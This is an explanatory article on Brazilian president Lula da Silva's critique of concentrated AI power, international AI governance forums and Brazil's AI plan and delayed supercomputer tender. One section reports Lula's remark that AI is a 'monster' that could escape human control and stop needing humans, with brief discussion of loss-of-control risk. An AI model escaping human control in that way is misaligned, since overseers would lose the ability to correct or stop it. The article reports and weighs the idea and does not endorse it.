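# Lula da Silva on AI governance and the concentration of AI power in rich countries

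## Lula's argument that AI concentrates power, and the evidence for it

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva (Lula), the president of Brazil, has persistently criticized the concentration of power over artificial intelligence. He trained as a lathe operator, worked in the metal plants around São Paulo and in the late 1970s led the metalworkers' union there through strikes that defied the military dictatorship. He governed Brazil from 2003 to 2010. In 2018 he went to prison on corruption convictions and served 580 days. The Supreme Court annulled the convictions in 2021, ruling that the court that tried him had lacked jurisdiction. This allowed him to run in 2022, and he won. On 25 October 2026 he won again, with 51.77% of valid votes to Senator Flávio Bolsonaro's 48.23%, as the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, reported that night in *Lula é reeleito presidente com quase 52% dos votos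 válidos*. He was the first presidential candidate to win after trailing in the first round since Brazil adopted runoffs in 1988, according to *Lula conquista virada inédita no segundo turno e é reeleito* (Santos, 2026).

Lula approaches technology as a union man. Verdélio (2024) reports in *Lula attends International Labor Organization meeting* that he called himself "the workers' representative" before addressing the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, in June 2024. He told the delegates that earlier industrial revolutions widened what people could do, but "it was the workers' struggle that disciplined and democratized their use". On this view, bargaining determines who gains from a machine, and the weaker party needs organisation and a part in the negotiations. Much of what Lula says about AI applies the same idea to countries.

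### The argument, step by step

Lula has never laid out this argument as a single chain of reasoning, but its steps appear in three speeches. He gave the first in Geneva on 13 June 2024, and his office published it as *President Lula's statement during the launch of the Global Coalition* (2024). The second opened the UN General Assembly debate that September. The third, which is the fullest on AI, was at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026.

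Lula's argument starts with ownership. In New York, he said that growing asymmetries in AI were producing "a true oligopoly of knowledge" (*Speech by President Lula at the opening*, 2024). An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers, and he said this one consisted of a small number of people and companies, with headquarters in an even smaller number of countries. The Portuguese original, *Discurso de abertura da 79ª Assembleia Geral da ONU* (2024), has "oligopólio do saber", and *saber* covers know-how as well as knowledge. His complaint therefore concerns who is able to build AI systems, as well as market share. In Geneva he had already pointed to the uneven spread of compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. In New Delhi he added infrastructure and capital, according to India Empire's *Digital World Home* (2026).

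The companies that own the machinery also need data. In Geneva, Lula said that a handful of firms compete to obtain "our data, our attention and our time". Later, in New Delhi, he extended the point to businesses and public bodies, saying that they and citizens all generate data that a few conglomerates appropriate "without equivalent return in value generation and income in our territories". *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) quotes the New Delhi passage.

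The third step in Lula's argument is about who gains. If the raw material comes from everywhere and the profits go to the owners, AI will widen the gap between countries. In Geneva, he warned that people would have to act so that the benefits did not go only to "the same countries that always get the better part". This fits his long-held view of the world economy. In his account, data flows from poor countries to rich ones, as interest does. In New York, he turned to debt immediately after discussing AI, and said that African governments borrow at up to eight times Germany's interest rate. He called this a Marshall Plan in reverse, with the poorest financing the richest.

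The last step in Lula's argument is that economic control of AI becomes political control. Planalto, the presidential palace, headlined his New Delhi speech "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination" in *Mission to India* (2026). This can happen in two ways. The first is through elections. As Asianet Newsable summarised his remarks, business models that depend on personal data and sensational content feed political radicalisation, and AI-made falsehoods distort the vote. The second is by weakening the state's ability to enforce its laws. In New York he defined sovereignty as the right to make laws, settle disputes and enforce rules within a territory, "including the digital environment", and he spoke of platforms that think themselves above the law. A government that cannot enforce its rules on the services its citizens use has lost part of that right, even if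 its elections are unaffected. People in this debate call what it has lost digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to control the data, infrastructure and rules on which its digital services depend.

Lula's tone has hardened over time. In Geneva he said that AI would "tend to reinforce" hierarchies if nobody acted. Three months later he described the concentration as already advancing. At the BRICS summit in Rio in 2025 he warned against AI as "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", a line that D'Auria reported in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. By 2026 he was calling it domination. At the UN that September he said that "techno-oligarchs" wanted neoliberalism without rules, in a speech that also attacked the six-day working week, as Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026) reported. He typically treats the power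 of platform owners and the power of employers who set shifts as parts of the same problem.

Lula does not oppose AI itself. In New Delhi he credited it with gains in medicine, public services and food security, and grouped it with aviation, atomic energy and genetic engineering as technologies with a "dual character". He wants every state to take part in AI governance, the laws, agreements and institutions that decide how people build and use AI, and he wants developing countries to build their own systems. Brasil de Fato's *At the ILO, Lula advocates taxing the super-rich* reports that in Geneva he departed from his script to call for an AI project of the Global South, the developing countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia, and said that changing the present situation was "a revolutionary task".

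### The "monster" remark

On 25 June 2026 Lula gave a different kind of warning about AI in Três Lagoas, in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul, where the state oil company Petrobras was restarting work on a fertiliser plant. He said his intuition was that AI was a monster that would escape human knowledge and regulate itself. The day was not far off, he said, when it would no longer need human beings, and people would then be losing control of something they had created. *Lula alerta para risco da IA* (Emilio, 2026) quotes these remarks. Lula also said that he preferred dealing with human intelligence, and that an algorithm has no heart and does not hold out a hand to those in need.

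Many AI researchers take loss of control seriously, and some governments now plan for it. It is harder to tell whether Lula does. He offered the thought as an intuition at an event about fertiliser, then moved straight on to solidarity and feeling. He did not raise the subject in Geneva or New York. In New Delhi, reporters recorded his warnings about disinformation, autonomous weapons and the exploitation of labour. The closest he came to the subject there was saying that putting human beings "at the centre of our decisions is an urgent task", as quoted by Millennium Post in *'Putting humans at centre of our decisions an urgent task'*. That can mean keeping people in charge of machines, but in context it reads more like a call for social policy. Two days before Três Lagoas, he had again called for multilateral rules and for each country's freedom to choose its own technological path, as Inversor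 Latam reported in *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

On this record, the remark is an aside, since Lula has so far attached no proposal to it. It may be sincere, and a president can turn an intuition into policy by repeating it often enough.

The worry that AI will regulate itself is also hard to reconcile with the main argument, in which the number of owners matters because they control what they own. If AI is going to regulate itself, then nobody controls it, and a fairer distribution of ownership would not help much. The remedies can also conflict. Spreading capable models to more countries weakens an oligopoly, but it creates more places where something could go wrong and makes a dangerous model harder to recall. The two worries can be combined, since a few companies racing one another might take risks that affect billions of people who had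 no say. That would be a strong argument for Lula's position on global rules, but he did not make it in Três Lagoas.

### Where the compute, money and models are

His first step is the easiest to test, because several groups have counted. They counted different things, and the differences matter.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, examines the concentration of computing power using a list of about 500 large AI machines. The United States hosted roughly 75% of their combined performance in early 2025, and China about 15%. Companies owned 80% of the performance on the list, up from 40% in 2019, while the share held by universities and government laboratories fell. The American share is uncertain because the list covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world total and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines.

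Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, researchers at the University of Oxford, looked instead at the data centres where the big cloud companies rent out AI computing. They found that only 32 countries had such facilities, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the ones that other organisations use for AI work. *The New York Times* published the figures in June 2025. This measure suits Lula's argument better because it separates where a data centre is from who runs it, and a company based in Seattle can control a data centre in Brazil.

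Investment is even more lopsided. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI during 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures cover money going into private AI companies, but not government programmes or what large firms spend from their own profits, so they understate investment in China, where the state plays a larger part. The same report counted 40 "notable" new models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from the whole of Europe. Which models count as notable is a matter of judgement, but no plausible change in the criteria would put Latin America near the top.

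UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, found in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounted for 40% of the world's business spending on research and development. That figure covers all industries, including carmakers and drug companies, so it is better evidence of corporate concentration in general than of concentration in AI.

AI spending has grown quickly since these counts were made, so their ranking of countries is more reliable than their absolute figures. But the counts are consistent on the main point, and Lula is right about ownership. If anything, his phrase "a small number of companies" understates how concentrated it is.

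The later steps of Lula's argument rest on weaker evidence. One is the claim that conglomerates appropriate data without an equivalent return. Unlike iron ore, data can be copied while the original stays where it was. Brazilians who hand over their data also get search, maps and chatbots in exchange, often at no charge. Showing that this return falls short would require an estimate of what the data and the services are each worth, and Lula offers none. His argument is stronger when it rests on the expense of turning data into a model, which is far greater than that of copying it. The Brazilian state could therefore hold all the data its citizens produce and still lack the computers to do much with it.

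Brazil's own public purchasing sends money to foreign technology companies. Dias cites a 2025 study that found more than $200 million of public spending on Google products over three and a half years. In New Delhi, after his speech on domination, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, discussed attracting investment in data centres and came away with a promise to deepen the partnership. Critics may call that hypocrisy, but it can also serve as evidence for his thesis, since even a head of government who objects to these companies' power found that he had to deal with one of them.

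The access that companies get at such summits may point to political control. Apar Gupta, whom Dias quotes, wrote that the New Delhi format gave multinationals "parity with sovereign governments" while civil society was left out. But access does not show that companies dominate governments. A stronger test is whether a government can make these companies obey a law they dislike, and Brazil has been testing this at home in its disputes with the platforms.

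### Is it really the rich countries?

Ownership of AI is concentrated in the United States and China, with every other country far behind. This does not quite match the divide between rich and poor countries that listeners often hear in Lula's argument, and that he encourages them to hear. Germany, Japan and Canada are rich, but they also rent most of their AI from abroad. The World Bank has for decades classed China, the second power in AI, as a middle-income country.

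Lula's more careful wording, "an even smaller number of countries", allows for this and is accurate. In India he said he wanted to strengthen the Global South so that the world would never again enter "a cold war between two powers". In October 2026, the day after his re-election, the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service quoted him as saying that he did not want to depend on a Chinese or American AI (RT en Español, *Lula defiende una IA brasileña*, 2026).

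Lula has stayed open to both Chinese and Western-led diplomatic initiatives on AI. In New Delhi he spoke of China's plan for an international AI cooperation body focused on developing countries, and of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of the G7 group of rich democracies. He said neither could replace the United Nations, according to the news agency ANBA. Xi Jinping has used language similar to Lula's. In Shanghai in July 2026, the Chinese president asked that AI not create a "new historical injustice" and announced initiatives for the Global South, as Brasil de Fato reported in *Xi Jinping pede que IA não crie 'nova injustiça histórica'* (2026). Lula's argument about concentration should apply to a supplier in Shenzhen as much as to one in California. The New Delhi speech and the October remark both suggest that he would apply it evenly, rather than seeing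 dependence when an American company offers Brazil its technology and cooperation when the Chinese state does.

### What open-weight models change

China also supplies the strongest evidence against the "oligopoly of knowledge". Laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team give away open-weight models, which oligopolists do not usually do with their products. Anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on suitable hardware. A university in Recife can adapt one of these models to Brazilian Portuguese or to the forms of the public health service, and keep running it without asking permission. If it uses its own machines, no data goes back to the developer, so the second step of Lula's argument, the one about data, fails in that case.

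Still, a downloaded model provides only part of the knowledge used to build it. The parameters produced by training seldom come with the training data or the full training method, and they never come with the computing power used to produce them. Running the largest models for millions of people requires expensive chips, so users still depend on the cloud companies. They also depend on developers in Hangzhou or Beijing to release the next version. A developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones, and a model that is no longer updated loses value within a year or so because the field moves so fast.

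So open weights weaken the oligopoly's control over the use of AI, but leave its control over production mostly intact. How much this should reassure Brazil depends on which kind of control matters more.

### Use and ownership

Brazilians already use AI widely. Jornal de Brasília reports in *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026) that Brazil leads Latin America in adopting AI and ranks second or third in the world for use of ChatGPT, depending on the metric. Emilio cites an Ipsos survey in which 71% of Brazilian adults with internet access had used a chatbot, against 62% worldwide. Both figures are weaker evidence of widespread use than they seem. Brazil has more than 200 million people, so a high rank in total use partly reflects its size. Google, which sells a chatbot, commissioned the survey, and it counted even people who had tried a chatbot only once. It also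 left out Brazilians who are offline, the group Lula had in mind in Geneva when he said that a third of humanity had no internet.

Still, the numbers support an objection to Lula's argument. Countries have often grown richer by using technologies they did not invent or own. Most countries have never built a commercial airliner, for example, but they benefit from air travel. If a nurse in Manaus and a software firm in Florianópolis work better with an American chatbot, much of the gain stays in Brazil as wages, profits and shorter queues. On this view, Lula should look at the gains from using AI rather than at who owns it, and a campaign for national ownership could leave Brazilians with worse tools at a higher price.

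The ChatGPT rankings do not count against Lula's argument, because using a service is different from owning it. A heavy user with no alternative is in a weaker position than a light one, because the supplier can raise the price, change the terms or withdraw the service. James Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist whom Dias quotes, describes the role left to the Global South as that of "consumer and data supplier", and high use is to be expected in a country with that role. According to an opinion article published in March 2024 by IHU (2024), an institute at the Jesuit university Unisinos, more than 70% of Brazilian universities had handed their email and file storage to Google and Microsoft. Those universities use the services every day, but it is unclear whether they could leave.

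Figures on adoption and market share do not settle the dispute, because both sides can accept every figure given so far. Evidence on how hard it is to switch suppliers would help. If a ministry can move to another supplier, or to an open-weight model on its own servers, in a few months and at modest cost, then it is not very dependent on its current supplier and the objection to Lula is strong. If the move takes years or fails, Lula has the stronger argument. Governments could test this at low cost by requiring a few agencies to try switching.

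Prices over a longer period would also be informative. Competition among American and Chinese suppliers should keep lowering what Brazilian buyers pay for a given level of capability, whereas an oligopoly that had locked in its customers would eventually charge them more.

To see where the gains from AI end up, economists could compare what Brazilian firms and households pay abroad for AI and cloud services with what they gain in output, industry by industry. If the third step of Lula's argument is right, the payments will grow faster than the gains. The opposing view implies that the gains will grow faster and that many Brazilian companies will build on foreign models.

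The strongest evidence would come from a crisis in which a foreign government ordered its companies to cut off Brazilian customers, or threatened to during a trade dispute. If hospitals and banks carried on with substitutes, domestic ownership would seem nonessential. If the threat alone made Brazil's government change a law, that would be domination in the sense Lula meant in New Delhi, and surveys of chatbot use would not have revealed it beforehand.

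## Who should write the rules: the G7, G20, BRICS and the United Nations

Lula's first remedy for this dependence is a set of common rules that governments would negotiate, with every state represented and the United Nations at the centre. In June 2024 he told the G7 that AI needed intergovernmental governance in which all states had a seat, and he repeated the demand at the UN three months later.

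Lula's word "intergovernmental" puts governments first, which fits his complaint that companies already have too much say. Brazil became known in internet policy for a different model. Its Internet Steering Committee, created in 1995, seats ministries beside companies, academics and civil society groups, and in 2014 the country hosted NETmundial, a world conference with a similar mix of participants. Lula told the BRICS leaders in July 2025 that nobody could make progress on AI without the private sector and civil society, but he has not made clear in his speeches whether those groups would help to decide or only give advice.

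### The nuclear comparison

Lula's advisers say AI should not divide the world as nuclear technology did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country that joined agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate disarmament. Successive Brazilian governments called this bargain unequal, and Brazil stayed out until 1998. By then its navy had learned to enrich uranium on its own. Many Brazilian diplomats concluded that the countries that get ahead first will write rules in the name of safety that preserve their lead.

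The same history also supports a case for unequal rules. The treaty is unequal, but it binds its members, and nearly every state belongs to it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Anyone who thinks AI could cause harm on a similar scale might accept unequal rules to contain it, and Lula himself came close to describing such a danger in his "monster" remark.

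AI also differs from nuclear technology in that a trained model is a file anyone can copy, while an enrichment plant is a facility inspectors can find. Copying makes a permanent divide less likely in the use of AI than in nuclear technology, but it also makes an inspection regime much harder to run.

### From Apulia to Johannesburg

Lula attended the G7 summit in Apulia, Italy, as a guest. On 14 June 2024 he spoke in a session on AI that Pope Francis also addressed, and asked for AI that was safe, transparent and "emancipatory", that protected personal data and that also reflected the Global South. In their communiqué, which guests did not sign, the G7 leaders instead prioritized making their national approaches more compatible. They also backed the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary list of commitments for developers of advanced AI that the seven had agreed in 2023, and planned a label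 for participating companies. None of these measures gave countries outside the G7 a role in making the rules. Two years later, at the G7 meeting in France, Lula was still asking for multilateral governance, Inversor Latam reported.

The G20, which brings together the largest rich and developing economies, gave Lula a better opportunity, because Brazil held the presidency in 2024. His government made AI for sustainable development and lower inequality a priority in the group's digital work. In their declaration at Rio de Janeiro that November, the leaders called for helping developing countries build AI capacity and promised further discussion of international governance that would take those countries' perspectives into account. They were more cautious about institutions, recognising a role for the UN in AI cooperation alongside other existing forums, whereas Lula wants the UN at the centre.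 The principles they reaffirmed, from the G20 and UNESCO, were voluntary. The leaders went no further even though Brazil was in the chair and the Biden administration, which was fairly friendly to UN work on AI, was still in office.

He got much more from BRICS, which Brazil, Russia, India and China founded and which South Africa, Iran, Egypt and others have since joined. At their Rio summit in July 2025, the leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI, and most of it resembles Lula's speeches. They put the United Nations at the core of that governance and affirmed each country's right to regulate AI within its own jurisdiction. They called for fair competition, open-source cooperation, and a balance between intellectual property and the public interest, including protection against the unauthorised use of people's data and creative work. They also covered workers'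 rights, energy use and training for developing countries.

Two months later he said that the Rio summit had taken important decisions on AI governance and had shown that BRICS could offer "concrete solutions" (*Discurso do presidente Lula na Cúpula Virtual do BRICS*, 2025). That description is generous, because the summit's statement contains no deadlines or penalties, and a BRICS government could honour all of it without changing its own practices. The statement is useful as a common negotiating position, which developing countries had lacked.

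At the Johannesburg G20 in November 2025, Lula warned against a new "digital" form of colonialism. The leaders backed an AI for Africa initiative, meant to widen the continent's access to computing power, training and data. The United States, which has by far the most computing power of any country, boycotted the summit, and the others agreed on AI and adopted their declaration without it. The United States then took over the G20 presidency for 2026.

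The texts from these meetings are closer to Lula's position when the United States is less involved in them. He can gather a large coalition for what he wants, but so far it has not included the United States, the government with the most to give up.

### Two speeches in New York

Lula gave AI a single sentence in his UN speech of September 2025. In Rev's transcript, *Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva Speaks at U.N*, he commits Brazil to "building multilateral governance" in line with the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Yet CEBRI (2025), a foreign policy institute in Rio, counted AI among the central themes of that year's Assembly. He spent longer on digital platforms and longer still on the climate, where he proposed a new council, linked to the General Assembly, with the power to monitor whether countries keep their commitments. He asked for nothing comparable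 on AI. A similar council for AI would be an obvious next step, and it would give critics a specific proposal to respond to.

He was angrier in September 2026, when he opened the debate for the tenth time. Xinhua's *Lula advierte de crisis de credibilidad de ONU y pide multilateralismo* (2026) reports that he asked for regulation of the big technology companies and of AI, and warned against developing technologies without rules, transparency or ethical limits. But he mainly criticized the UN itself. Its credibility "has never been so low", he said, in the English version by Lula da Silva and Fox (2026), *President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly*. He asked governments to choose between multilateralism and unilateralism, and blamed the veto for giving the great powers "the privilege of senselessness" (translated from Globalist's *Lula all'Onu*, 2026).

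Donald Trump told the same Assembly that day that AI ought to be called "superintelligence", according to Terra's *Veja como foi o discurso de Lula na Assembleia Geral da ONU* (2026). *Lula x Trump* (Pizarro, 2026) listed AI regulation among the subjects on which the two presidents presented different visions. Trump's remark does not by itself contradict Lula, since someone who expects superintelligence could want more rules or fewer. Trump's officials have stated the American position much more clearly elsewhere.

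Lula calls the UN a failure but also wants it to govern AI. These positions are compatible because his complaint is mostly about the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a decision. They are the same five countries that the nuclear treaty favours (with Russia in the Soviet Union's place). The UN's work on AI belongs to the General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto. However, the Assembly's resolutions cannot compel states to do anything, which is largely why powerful states accept having no veto there.

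### What the UN now has

The Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments committed to closing digital divides, strengthening the international governance of AI and creating two bodies. Lula welcomed the prospect of inclusive digital governance that would soften the impact of AI, Itabira Online reported from the summit that approved the texts. But two days later, in a speech published by the United Nations, he called the Pact's reach limited and said its difficult approval was a sign that countries were losing their ability to negotiate together.

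One of the two bodies is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Assembly set up by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They produce an annual report on what researchers know about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it.

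The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others compare approaches. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the first in Geneva in July 2026 with a call for worldwide governance of AI, according to Correio do Povo's *Chefe da ONU pede governança mundial da IA* (2026). The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Both bodies deal only with civilian uses of AI, which excludes the autonomous weapons that Lula warned about in New Delhi.

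None of this is binding. The Compact is a political commitment, the panel provides information, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Every state can now take part, as Lula asked, but they have very little to decide.

Guterres appears to agree that it is not enough. In September 2026 he asked for "global coordination" on AI safety (Estado de Minas, *Chefe da ONU pede 'coordenação global' sobre segurança da IA*, 2026). On 23 November, at a conference in Barbados near the end of his term, he asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. The main obstacle, noted in Folha de S.Paulo's *Chefe da ONU pede acordo global para conter riscos da IA* (2026), is that the United States and China are competing to lead the industry. Even if states met the deadline, a framework built on principles could be as voluntary as the Compact.

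### The American objection

The day after Lula's 2025 speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House had published that July, explains why. It objects that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

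A serious argument against one state, one vote is that governments that build none of the technology could slow it down for those that do. Everyone, including people in poor countries, would then wait longer for new medicines or cheaper services. Negotiators also work slowly, so a treaty written for one year's systems might come into force after developers had moved on to quite different ones. An international bureaucracy is hard to close even if its rules turn out to be mistaken, whereas a country that regulates badly on its own leaves others free to do better.

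The present UN bodies do not exercise "centralized control", though, since the panel may not prescribe policy. The American worry makes more sense as a prediction. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 on much the same terms, to assess the science without prescribing policy, and signed a climate convention four years later. Lula presumably hopes for something similar. The American objection is also fairly recent. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors and passed without a vote. A later administration could change course again.

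Lula has replied by questioning motives. "Attacks on regulation serve to cover up hidden interests", he said in the 2025 speech that Rev transcribed. He was talking about platforms, and in some cases he may be right. But the remark does not address the argument about delay, and a government could reasonably worry about delay without having hidden interests.

### Would a smaller group do better?

Others accept the need for international rules but doubt that 193 governments can write them. The concentration that Lula complains about supports their case, because so much of the computing power is in two countries that an agreement between them would cover most of the danger from the most advanced systems. Each additional party to the negotiations could refuse to agree.

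Small groups have also moved faster. The G7 launched its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published its code of conduct that October. The UN took more than 21 months to get from the Compact to the first meeting of the Dialogue. Bodies outside the UN can make law too. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which is binding on states that ratify it. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay but not Brazil.

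Lula's best answer concerns what the rules would cover. The United States and China might agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, because both fear what terrorists could do with them. They have much less reason to agree on paying for Brazilian data, protecting the workers who label it or making models work in Guarani. If the rules are to cover those things, the countries that want them have to help write them. In New Delhi, Lula said global governance of AI had become strategic because the technology was advancing quickly "while multilateralism is dangerously retreating", according to ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*.

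A small group is also useful only if it includes the parties that have to comply. China is not in the G7 and the United States is not in BRICS, so each group can move quickly partly because it does not need the other side's agreement.

The two approaches can be combined. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force to write standards against money laundering. More than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to those standards, and Brazil became a full member in 2000. This has changed what governments do more effectively than most UN declarations, but most of those countries follow rules they had no part in drafting, which is exactly what Lula objects to. Whether this model suits AI depends on how urgent the danger is. If a severe accident could happen within a few years, it looks attractive for a few capable states to write rules quickly and bring in the others later. If the main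 harm is a slow transfer of income and power, as in Lula's usual account, then who writes the rules is a large part of the problem.

### The company BRICS keeps

The most damaging criticism of Lula's position is that several of his BRICS partners use AI to watch and silence their own citizens. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights when police used facial recognition to identify him and arrest him in the Moscow metro. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones, facial recognition and a phone app to enforce compulsory veiling. China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, require its output to uphold "core socialist values". When such governments sign a statement on each country's right to regulate AI in its own way, critics can fairly ask how they intend to use that right.

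Lula said in 2025 that regulation does not mean restricting free expression, and that what is already illegal offline should be illegal online too. That may answer concerns about censorship in Brazil, where courts are independent and an opposition can win elections, but it does not answer them in Iran, where offline law already restricts free expression.

He could say, more persuasively, that any universal body will include these governments, and that rules that excluded China would not cover the second-largest AI power. That is true and a good reason to negotiate with them, but it doesn't justify leaving their conduct out of the agreement. The BRICS leaders wrote about privacy and human rights in general terms, but accepted no outside scrutiny of police or intelligence agencies. A UN agreement built on that statement would constrain an American company that collects data in Recife more than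 it would constrain the Iranian police. If Lula wants to show that digital sovereignty does more than protect governments from scrutiny, he could ask for a limit on state surveillance that his own partners would find inconvenient.

### China's organisation

China also proposed its own institution in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would coordinate rules and share AI capacity with developing countries, and they criticised the prospect of AI becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The appeal for Brazil is easy to see, because China can offer models, engineers and money, whereas the UN can offer mainly reports and seats on its bodies.

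Lula welcomes the Chinese body but does not think it can replace the UN. That is a sensible position for a country that wants help from everyone. It also follows from his own argument, because an organisation based in Shanghai and dependent on Chinese funds would give China, one of the two dominant powers, considerable influence over other countries.

Brazil's position will be harder to hold if the Chinese body and the UN Dialogue diverge. Suppose the Chinese body offered cheap computing power to members that adopted its technical standards, while the UN Dialogue was still producing only summaries. Many developing countries would take the offer, and Brazil would be defending the central role of a forum that its allies had less and less reason to use.

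## Brazil's AI plan and the attempt to build its own capacity

Lula's second remedy, which Brazil can pursue without other governments' agreement, is to build its own computing power, data and models. He argues that a country that only buys AI depends on those who sell it. At a meeting on digital sovereignty on 11 August 2026, he said Brazil was close to becoming "dono do seu próprio nariz" (literally "owner of its own nose", meaning its own master). He added that Brazil was ready "not to compete with China or with the United States" but with itself, as Abrão (2026) reported in *Lula defende soberania digital*.

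Lula wants Brazil to concentrate on farming, health and energy, where it has expertise and unusual data, and on AI that works well in Portuguese. One domestic obstacle, he said, is that ministries and the armed forces hoard their records to keep power. He wants Serpro and Dataprev, the two federal data-processing companies, to bring those records together. That would make public AI systems more useful, but it would also give whoever governs Brazil a fuller view of each citizen, which is a reason to settle the safeguards first.

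Nine days later he sounded more competitive, telling an audience in Rio Grande do Norte that neither the Chinese nor the Americans were better than Brazilians and that "we are going to enter this market", according to Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*. Competing in the world market would require far more money than serving Brazil's own needs, and his government's budget is much closer to what Brazil's own needs would require.

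### What the plan contains

In March 2024 Lula asked his national science council for an AI plan, and he received it that July at a science conference in Brasília. The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), titled "IA para o Bem de Todos" (AI for the Good of All), runs from 2024 to 2028. Its budget is about R$23 billion, or $4.4 billion at the August 2026 exchange rate.

More than half of that, R$12.7 billion, is repayable credit. About R$5.6 billion is grants from the National Fund for Scientific and Technological Development (FNDCT), and R$2.9 billion comes from the ordinary federal budget. Companies and other sources supply the rest. The government therefore planned to spend roughly R$8.5 billion that it would not get back. Some of this money is not new, because the FNDCT already funded research and could have spent its share on other sciences.

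Most of the budget has little to do with sovereignty. The largest item by far is R$9.1 billion for using AI in the government's industrial policy, a goal that companies could meet with American software. The three items closest to Lula's argument are R$1.8 billion for an AI supercomputer, R$1.1 billion for language models trained on Brazilian data and R$1 billion for a government cloud. Together they make up about a sixth of the total.

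### The August 2026 announcement

The event in Rio Grande do Norte on 20 August launched a R$2.3 billion package. About R$1 billion was for a supercomputer at a science park in Macaíba, near the state capital, Natal. The other R$1.3 billion was for computing infrastructure in Rio de Janeiro, built with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek and used mainly to develop language models. Ayres reported for Reuters that officials expected the American chipmaker Nvidia to win the tender for the Macaíba supercomputer. The science minister, Luciana Santos, had said so publicly a week earlier, even though the contract was to be awarded by open competition.

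The R$2.3 billion package carries out part of the R$23 billion plan, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice. The money comes from the FNDCT. In its *Termo de Referência* (2026), FACC, the foundation buying the supercomputer, lists the purchase as the plan's first action.

The government had planned one large supercomputer but decided to acquire two, one American and one Chinese, as The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower* explained. It described the strategy as "not to depend on a single company, technology or country". In July Brazil had also signed the founding document of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026).

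Other parts of the announcement were at an earlier stage. The Brazilian cloud was still an agreement between two public agencies, Serpro and the state development bank BNDES, to design a project. A partnership with Spain to develop chips on RISC-V, an open design standard that anyone may use without a licence, could take 10 to 15 years.

### Delivery so far

The new supercomputer is well behind schedule. By October 2025, the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), which will run it, had a committee to write the specification, according to a science ministry order (MCTI, 2025). The tender followed in August 2026, with bids due on 8 October. FACC then moved the deadline to 4 November, after the presidential runoff (Queiroz, 2026, *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*).

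On 29 October, four days after Lula's re-election, FACC suspended the tender without setting a new date. Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, found that the tender documents contradicted one another. One required a performance guarantee of 10% of the contract and another required 5%, a difference of about R$48 million. Once FACC republishes the tender, bidders will have 35 working days, so FACC will probably choose a supplier in 2027. The supplier may then take up to 520 days to deliver. The government had expected to switch the supercomputer on by the end of 2027, but Queiroz puts delivery in 2028 or even 2029.

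FACC will pay the first of three equal instalments when it signs the contract. It has not signed one, so none of the R$959 million has reached a supplier. The Chinese partnership is due to start in July 2027 and spread its spending over five years. After more than two years, the plan's two largest computing projects have produced no machine. Spending on the rest of the plan is harder to interpret, because a large total of approved loans does not necessarily mean there is much working AI.

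BeBeez reported that Eviden, a French supercomputer maker, expanded LNCC's existing machine, Santos Dumont, as part of the plan. Researchers can now use the added capacity.

The national language model was still at the planning stage in August 2026. Brazil has Portuguese-language models, but some of the best known began outside the plan. Maritaca AI, a company in Campinas, published its first Sabiá models in 2023, a year before the PBIA.

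### Tax breaks for data centres

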